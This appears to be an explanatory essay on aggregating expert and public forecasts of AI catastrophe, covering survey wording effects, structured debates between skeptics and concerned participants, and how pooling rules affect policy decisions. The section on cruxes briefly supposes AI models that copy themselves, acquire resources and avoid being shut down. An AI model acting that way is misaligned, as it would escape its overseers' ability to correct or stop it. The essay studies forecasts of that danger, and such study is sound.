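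Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of working hours, another expects 18%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. The average variance within the forecasts is 16. The central estimates are each 4 points from their mean of 14%, so the variance between them is also 16, which makes an even split. The pooled forecast has a variance of 32 and a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Someone who consulted only one of these experts would get a range about 30% too narrow, even if that expert had described their uncertainty honestly.

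LEAP's result is for questions about the progress and use of AI, but a similar calculation works for a yes-or-no event such as extinction. If the mean probability is p and each person's probability is pᵢ, then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The total variance is the sum of the uncertainty within people and the disagreement between them. The answers to the 2023 question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which gives a total variance of 0.136. Uncertainty within people accounts for 0.083 of this, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.053, or 39%.

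The mean alone doesn't show how much of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement. A mean of 16.2% could come from every researcher saying 16.2%, with no disagreement, or from 16.2% of them being certain of catastrophe and the rest certain of survival, in which case all the uncertainty would come from disagreement. The difference matters for deciding what to do next, because researchers who disagree might learn from each other's evidence, but researchers who are all equally unsure need new evidence. Grace and colleagues publish the standard deviation with the mean, which is enough for a reader to tell these cases apart.

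### Aggregates that differ more than tenfold

Anyone who looks for a single expert estimate of AI risk will find pooled figures that differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Survey | Event | Horizon and condition | Pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2030, if progress is rapid | 1% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
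| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, including $100 billion in losses | By late 2030, with no additional measures | 21.5% (mean) |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date, if companies are largely unimpeded | 50.5% (mean) |

Such a spread may be a reason to distrust all the aggregates and rely on one's own estimate, depending on why the aggregates differ. The two figures from Grace and colleagues come from the same answers, so the threefold gap between them is not a disagreement.

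Much of the gap between LEAP's 1% and the Delphi study's 21.5%, which cover nearly the same five years, comes from the choice of event. LEAP's median for the smaller harm event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, was 62% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts when such an event would happen, if it happens at all, and they gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. Someone who held both opinions would put the chance of such an event by 2031 at about 15%, fairly close to the Delphi figure.

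The two panels don't necessarily agree. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths and can result from any kind of AI failure, so it should be more likely than a catastrophe from just one of 24 risks, unless the Delphi experts were thinking mainly of harms such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard that 2.5% and 21.5% would also meet.

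The researchers and the Harvard audience were asked about the same event, so the event can't explain the difference between their answers. A reader who trusts the two groups equally might want to average their answers, but the result depends on the weighting. The combined mean is 18.4% if every respondent counts equally and 33.4% if each survey counts equally. The second method gives each member of the audience about fifteen times as much weight as a researcher.

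## Experiments on how the question is asked

In the surveys above, different people answered questions about different events. Researchers have also kept the people and the event the same and changed only how they asked the question. In the most extreme case, this lowered the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside their 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website for finding online study participants. The survey first asked for the risks as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw the probabilities of ten events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

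| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers as odds were lower by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI.

The percentages may have been too high. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, and averaging does not always remove the error. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. She told a journalist she had to be an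 optimist about AI causing extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

The odds may have been too low. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. If so, the organisers' choice of examples determined the number.

Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Lightning was a helpful comparison because its probability is fairly close to that of a fatal sting, but nobody knows which familiar event is about as likely as extinction.

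The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so it can't show which mattered more. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed testing the two separately. One group would see the same rare events written as percentages, and another would answer in odds after seeing more common events, such as a die landing on five.

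By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already held considered opinions and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be a factor of 600, enough to lower the experts' probability of AI extinction from 3% to 0.005%.

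The tournament's background material on AI also showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The list may have influenced the experts, though the superforecasters saw it too and gave a median of 0.38%.

Even surveys that use percentages can give different results. In an earlier survey of Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The two surveys sampled different people, so wording may explain only part of the gap between 15% and 2%.

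### Different wordings for AI researchers

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave each researcher one of three questions about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, chosen at random.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
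| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes one way the first event could happen, so a coherent person would not give it a higher probability. Yet its mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher, more than two and a half times the standard error of the difference, and its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but a group that adopted both means would be incoherent.

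Almost all of these researchers also divided 100% among five outcomes of human-level AI. Their mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with about 17% across the three direct questions. One would expect the mean for "extremely bad" to be higher, because that category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and the question assumed human-level AI would exist. Having to divide 100% may have made people think harder about good outcomes. The medians were much closer, and Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent.

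Questions about timing produced larger differences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The gap surprised Grace and colleagues, since an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks, but they found gaps of more than 60 years in all three of their surveys. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and people considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, only before the question about occupations.

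The format of the question affected the forecasts even when the milestone was the same. When researchers gave the probability that AI would be able to do every task within a certain number of years, their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. When others gave the number of years until the chance reached 50%, the result was 17 years. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. An estimate of AI risk by 2100 depends partly on when such AI arrives, so these differences could affect it too.

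### The 23% that was not a probability

In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported in their first LEAP paper that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a vote share, which is different from the chance that "rapid" would win the vote. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote, for example, may have a 90% chance of winning.

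Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal raised it with the institute and then published an analysis. The analysis distinguishes three questions because a footnote in the paper had described the survey question in yet another way.

| Question | One person's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the probability that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
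| What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

The main text reported an answer to the first question and the footnote described the second, but the survey asked the third. One person can consistently give all three answers in the table. Suppose they think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Their answer to the second question is

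23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 36%.

For the third question, titotal imagines a panel of 57. If the person expects 49 votes for "rapid" when progress is rapid and 11 when it isn't, the expected number is

23% × 49 + 77% × 11 = 19.7,

or 35% of the panel. (titotal's text gives 13 votes for the second case, which would make the answer 37%, but the published 35% follows from 11.)

The expected number is the best answer because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 11 votes, or about a fifth of the panel.

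The same assumptions can be applied in reverse to work out what the published 23% might have meant. If the experts answered the third question correctly and had this person's expectations about the panel, their average probability of rapid progress was about 6%, but if they answered the first question by mistake, it was 23%. We can't tell which, because different people may have answered different questions. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were being asked.

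The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself because researchers need to be able to score forecasts, and anyone will be able to count the panel's votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger added that it is useful to ask even someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened to predict what other experts will say, because researchers can reward accurate predictions. He also said that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence.

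Researchers have good reason to include such a question, because they can score the answers, but they shouldn't use it alone. As titotal points out, two people could both predict an even split for different reasons. One may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, while the other may think the panel will vote at random. To distinguish them, titotal proposes asking people first for their own probability, then for the chance that each option will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress really were rapid. Researchers should pool the first answer and can score the others.

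Bouchard also objected that even the slowest option, the "slow" scenario, included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An institute employee replied that "best matching" covered outcomes slower than this scenario, and that some panellists thought it had already happened. People evidently interpreted the same descriptions differently, which makes their answers hard to pool even if they all understood the question.

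### How errors affect each pooling rule

Some errors affect only a few answers. Suppose five people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The table shows what happens if one answer changes, or if a different question format divides everyone's odds by ten. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers and averages the other three.

| Rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 10% becomes 50% | Everyone's odds fall tenfold |
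|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.2% | 1.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 12% | 0.6% |

With n equally weighted people, changing one answer from p to q moves the arithmetic mean by (q − p)/n. If one of five people goes from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean falls by only 0.02 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, and the same change divides that person's odds by about 1,000. This divides the pooled odds by the nth root of 1,000, which is about 4 for five people. Going from 10% to 50% adds eight percentage points to the arithmetic mean but multiplies that person's odds by only nine, so it has a smaller effect on the geometric mean.

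One answer has little effect in a large survey. Among 1,321 respondents, dividing one person's odds by 1,000 would lower the pooled odds by about 0.5%. But a question format can affect many people at once. If a tenth of a survey's respondents answered in odds, and this format divided their odds by 600,000, as it did with the public's median, the pooled odds would fall by a factor of nearly four. The arithmetic mean would fall by only about a tenth, provided those people would otherwise have given typical answers.

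This favours the arithmetic mean when the unreliable answers are very low, but the arithmetic mean can do much worse when they are high. Suppose 98% of respondents put a risk at 0.1% and the other 2% misread the question and answer 50%. The arithmetic mean is 1.1%, eleven times what nearly everyone believes, while the geometric mean of odds is 0.11% and the median is 0.1%.

A few bad answers like these don't change the median much, but trimming is less reliable. In the five-person example, when the 10% becomes 50%, trimming removes the 50% but keeps the 30% it used to remove, and the trimmed mean more than doubles.

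Neither method can separate mistakes from sincere opinions. Someone who answers 50% may have misread the question or have good reasons to be worried. Trimming also changes the result when nobody has made a mistake. In the example it lowers the arithmetic mean from 9.2% to 5.3%, and in Bates's simulation it raised the geometric mean of odds. Written explanations, which LEAP collects, are a better way to identify people who misunderstood the question.

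No pooling rule can correct an error that affects everyone. Karger and colleagues used the median of the public's answers, and it still fell by a factor of 600,000. In the survey of researchers, asking about loss of control doubled the median but raised the mean by only a fifth. One likely reason is that people tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next.

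Asking randomly chosen groups in different ways, as Grace and colleagues did, can reveal a shared error but not which group is closer to the truth. Karger proposes testing the formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, then asking about extinction in whichever format produces the most accurate forecasts. He told Rodriguez and Harris that in early results from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate forecasts than others, but he did not yet know whether this would hold in a larger experiment.

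## Structured debates between skeptics and the concerned

If forecasters disagree because each knows things the others don't, their estimates should move closer together once they have shared what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which people with opposing views of AI risk argued at length. Their estimates barely moved, which suggests that most of the disagreement does not come from unshared evidence.

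### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments, which reward accuracy, suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030 the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions came. Good written reasons also earned prizes.

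Reciprocal scoring gives people a motive to learn what the other side thinks, but it measures how well they know other forecasters more directly than how well they know AI. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. The five experts with the best scores gave a median probability of 0.24% to extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Weighting people by these scores would therefore lower the pooled figure a great deal, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

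The table shows the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Here, extinction includes the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
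| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends a method such as the median when a set of forecasts may include badly calibrated outliers that can't be removed. In the institute's second study, for example, the 11 skeptics began with forecasts between 0.0000001% and 3%. The 3% forecast alone accounted for half of their mean of 0.54%, while their median was 0.1%.

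Part of the gap between superforecasters and experts was about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, respondents also estimated extinction risk assuming that it arrives by 2070. Without that assumption, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' (2% and 0.225%). With it, the ratio fell to six for extinction by 2100 (6% and 1%) and to just over two for extinction by 2200 (7% and 3%). The comparison is rough because the follow-up questions covered extinction from any cause.

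Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants later blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One found it hard to explore disagreements through comment threads and wanted calls. Another described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and notes that seemed hastily written. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

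Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They say the result would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence like careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the facts. In support, they report that people strongly concerned about AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

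### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its second study to rule out poor engagement as the explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The collaboration ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study.

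The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Skeptics also read a series of essays on why AI might matter enormously, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

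The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

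The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so even the direction of their shift depends on which of the two is used. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species went extinct after humans arose.

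Both groups could list the other's best arguments much as the other side gave them, which is decent evidence of understanding, although some participants still felt misunderstood. Karger told Rodriguez, in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. We can't tell from the study how typical this is, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already been through the tournament without becoming very worried.

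### The question that closed one point

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The best for bringing the sides together was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

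Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a pair of participants under the aliases Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if METR finds this | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

To get one chance for the finding, the researchers took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then

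22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2 = 21.6 points,

about one point less than now. (Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 1.2 points.)

The reduction is small partly because of the method. A coherent person can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, so Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by the chance Yael gives each, average to the current 22.9%. If Blake had also given the finding a 31.5% chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. The gaps in the last row are therefore better evidence about the disagreement than the one-point reduction, and they are at least 19 points whatever METR finds.

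A low estimate also limits how much someone can expect it to change. Someone at 0.1% can coherently assign at most a 10% probability to their estimate later exceeding 1%. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR made the finding, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

These conditional forecasts are fragile. Concerned participants were asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% figure is lower than their estimate without any such disaster.

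### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of harms over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of these harms.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
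| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the study's headline figures of 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics. Medians need not add up, so adding the first three rows instead gives about 40% for both groups.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Skeptics expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, some important tasks to still need people, and society to be slow or unwilling to use powerful AI.

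Timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the two groups' similar thousand-year totals cover different harms. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the skeptics' was 0.02%. For a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, the skeptics' median was higher, at 4% compared with 2%. Averaging the groups' totals would hide this difference.

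### How far to trust a theoretical argument

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to views that go beyond AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

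The two groups also disagreed about long chains of reasoning. Skeptics listed the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied their probabilities to get a low risk. Many of the concerned instead listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive, and got a high risk. Skeptics also doubted that an argument with many untested steps could support a confident forecast. One skeptic compared fears about AI to those about the Y2K computer bug.

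Another crux was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their probability of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. Experts chosen by the concerned side were to judge whether the solution qualified, so the skeptics' response may partly reflect distrust of the judges.

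Participants showed similar distrust in other answers. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

The tournament results also suggest that the disagreement isn't only about AI. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters. Domain experts' median probability of extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the ratio was about eight. General pessimism could explain this, but so could specialists' tendency to choose fields whose dangers already worry them.

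### What the midpoint represents

Extremizing assumes that forecasters hold separate evidence. These forecasters shared their evidence for two months, which should have removed much of the reason to extremize their estimates. Their remaining disagreement looks more like a difference in priors and methods than in evidence. Their estimates can still be averaged, but the result is hard to interpret.

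At the end of the project, the mean of all 22 forecasts was 12.1%, and the median was 2.2%. The median was the midpoint between the highest forecast among the skeptics, 2%, and the lowest among the concerned, 2.4%, because the groups were equal in size and their forecasts did not overlap. Adding a few more people to either group would have moved the median into that group's range.

Neither side's reasons support a figure of 12%. Most skeptics gave a small fraction of 1% because they expected change to be slow and thought many disasters would all have to happen. The median concerned participant gave 20% because humans could lose control to a more capable species. A participant called Pascal started at 9%, which is close to 12%, but based that figure on his or her own reasons rather than an average of other people's probabilities.

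An observer who can't decide between the two methods can coherently adopt the average, which puts the risk at 11.6% if they give Blake and Yael equal weight. If METR makes its finding, Yael will have predicted it better, and Raiffa's reweighting raises the observer's estimate to 20.7%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 8.8%. The 11.6% reflects indecision between two accounts of AI, not a third account in which the danger is moderate.

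### Equal weight for equally competent people

Some philosophers would say that the participants should have moved their probabilities to the middle. According to the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defended in 2007, people who disagree with an epistemic peer should give that person's opinion as much weight as their own. A peer is someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In Christensen's example, two friends work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has a good reason to assume the other made the mistake.

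Equal weight means that the friends should consider $43 and $45 about equally likely, not that they should believe the share is $44, which is probably wrong on either calculation. For Blake and Yael, the same reasoning leads to the observer's 11.6%, so the view can justify the average even though the average isn't a worked-out theory of the risk.

It is less clear whether the two sides are peers. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions, which is a reason not to favour either. But nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, whereas the friends at the restaurant have a record of doing the same kind of sum. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. The main reason to weight the two sides equally is that we don't know which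 is better.

The two sides were closer to sharing their evidence than people in most public debates are. It is harder to settle how they should judge each other's competence. A skeptic can't fairly dismiss the concerned just because their estimates are high, since the concerned could dismiss the skeptic's low estimates in the same way. But the skeptic also thinks the concerned put too much trust in untested theories, a complaint that applies to subjects other than AI. Elga allows for this in disputes such as the one over abortion, where opponents disagree about so many related matters that they may not regard each other as peers. That exception fits the AI debate well, but it is convenient for both sides, who can use it to keep their original estimates.

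An outsider with no opinion about the two methods has a better case for equal weighting, but must still choose whether to weight people or groups equally. If everyone in the tournament had given their group's median probability of AI extinction, weighting the 88 superforecasters and 29 experts equally as individuals would give an average of 1.0%, while weighting the two groups equally would give 1.7%. If the members of each group mostly reason the same way, weighting individuals equally gives the larger group's reasoning extra weight just because more people who use it took part.

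The weights need not stay equal. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR would make its finding by the end of 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. If an observer starts with equal weights on people with those two forecasts, the finding would shift the weights to 25 to 1 in favour of the concerned, while no finding by the deadline would shift them only to about 4 to 3 in favour of the skeptics. Both shifts assume that people who are better at predicting AI's capabilities are also better at judging its dangers.

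## What a pooled number does to a policy decision

A government that has to decide whether to restrict AI can't wait for skeptics and the concerned to agree. Suppose it treats each expert as having a model of AI, and gives each model a weight equal to the chance that it is the right one. Suppose also that everyone agrees on how bad each outcome would be. For any option, let L₁ be the loss if a catastrophe happens and L₀ the loss if it doesn't. The expected loss under expert i's model is pᵢL₁ + (1 − pᵢ)L₀, and the weighted average over all the models is

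w₁[p₁L₁ + (1 − p₁)L₀] + … + wₙ[pₙL₁ + (1 − pₙ)L₀] = pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀,

where p is the linear pool, w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. The individual forecasts affect the decision only through this average.

This is the best case for averaging probabilities. Averaging over experts is the same calculation that one person makes when averaging over their own hypotheses. It assumes that one of the experts' models is right, not that each expert holds a separate part of the evidence.

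### Thresholds

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a $50 billion measure would certainly prevent it. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, since 5% of $1 trillion is $50 billion. One expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 25%, and the government weights the two estimates equally.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Decision | Weight on the worried expert needed to pass 5% |
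|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.6% | Adopt | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.8% | Decline | 68% |

If the weights are the chances that each expert is right, following the logarithmic pool is an expensive mistake. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $125.5 billion, $75.5 billion more than adopting the measure. But if the two figures are noisy estimates of the same risk, 1.8% may be nearer the truth, in which case the measure would cost $32 billion more than it saves. The government therefore needs a view about why the experts disagree before it can choose a pooling rule.

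The choice of rule doesn't affect the decision if the threshold is above or below both results. At a threshold of 1% the government adopts the measure under either rule, and at 15% it declines under either.

### The risk that a measure removes

Few measures would remove the whole risk. Suppose the worried expert thinks a licensing law would cut the 25% risk by a tenth, or 2.5 percentage points. The other expert thinks it would cut the 0.1% risk by half, or 0.05 points. The mean reduction is 1.3 points. Someone who knew only the average risk and the average effect would multiply 12.55% by 30% and get 3.8 points, almost three times as much. If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the law is worth about $13 billion, but that person would value it at about $38 billion.

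The mistake arises because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages:

mean reduction = mean risk × mean effect + covariance of risk and effect.

Here the covariance is −2.5 points because the expert who sees more risk expects the law to remove a smaller share of it. If the worried expert instead expected the law to remove half the risk and the other expected it to remove a tenth, the mean reduction would be 6.3 points. The average risk and the average effect would be unchanged, so a government given only those two averages could not tell which case it was in.

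A reader made a related objection in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 AI as Normal Technology essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If we were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, a forecast that took our efforts into account would put the risk of an impact near zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that we needn't divert asteroids. A forecaster can leave human action out of an estimate for asteroids, but not for AI, since people build it. It is also unclear what would count as "AI without safety work", as Christiano suspected too.

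Probabilities of AI catastrophe can be useful for policy, contrary to the reader's conclusion. To judge a law, a government needs two forecasts from each person, one with the law and one without it. The difference is that person's estimate of how much the law reduces the risk. Neither forecast has to assume a world without any safety work. By the same reasoning as before, the expected benefit depends on the weighted average of these differences. The Delphi study's estimates with and without practical precautions are a step in this direction, but they don't concern any particular law.

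### What it is worth to know who is right

Two experts who both say 12.55% have the same linear pool as the pair at 0.1% and 25%, and the government would adopt the $50 billion measure in either case. The experts who both say 12.55% have no disagreement to resolve, but with the pair at 0.1% and 25%, the government should be willing to pay a lot to find out which expert is right before it decides. If it could find out immediately, there would be a 50% chance that it spends $50 billion and a 50% chance that it does nothing and accepts an expected loss of $1 billion. That averages $25.5 billion, compared with $50 billion for adopting the measure now, so the information is worth $24.5 billion.

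Research takes time, and a catastrophe could happen while the government waits. If a tenth of the danger fell during the study, the study would be worth only about half as much. Waiting would be pointless if the measure worked only when adopted at once.

Evidence can change an estimate without changing the decision. An observer who weights Blake and Yael equally starts at 11.6%, then moves to 20.7% if METR makes its finding and to 8.8% if it doesn't. All three figures are above the 5% threshold for the $50 billion measure, so the government should buy it without waiting for METR. For a $150 billion measure, the threshold is 15%. The government would decline that measure now but adopt it if METR made its finding, so learning the result early would be worth about $13 billion.

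An official who receives only a pooled figure can't work any of this out. Seeing the spread of the forecasts would help, but the official also needs to know what evidence would distinguish between the experts' views and how soon anyone could get it.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees about the losses, but people who disagree about AI often want different things as well. Suppose A and B both support a treaty that pauses work on superintelligence. A expects the pause to be long and wants a long one, because a short pause would use up political goodwill for nothing. B expects the pause to be short and wants a short one, because a long pause would delay too many benefits.

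| | Chance that the pause is long | Value if long | Value if short | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +1 | −3 | +0.6 |
| B | 10% | −3 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Averages | 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both expect to gain 0.6 from the treaty. A government that averages their probabilities and their values separately gets −1 and rejects it. Changing the pooling rule for probabilities doesn't change this result, because the average of their values for the treaty is −1 whether the pause is long or short.

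Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this conflict is general. They assumed that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any probabilities its members all share, and that it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, which is a version of the Pareto principle. Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which the group adopts one person's probabilities regardless of everyone else's, meets all these conditions.

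The treaty shows roughly why. If the group tries to respect the agreement by using A's values alone, it accepts the treaty whenever its probability of a long pause is above 75%, which leaves some room for B's opinion. But suppose A valued a short pause at −8.9 instead of −3. A would still just favour the treaty, and so would B, but a group with A's values would need a probability above 89.9% to accept it. The rule for pooling beliefs ignores values, so it has to work in every such case. The group's probability must therefore be at least A's 90%, and similar cases in the other direction rule out anything higher.

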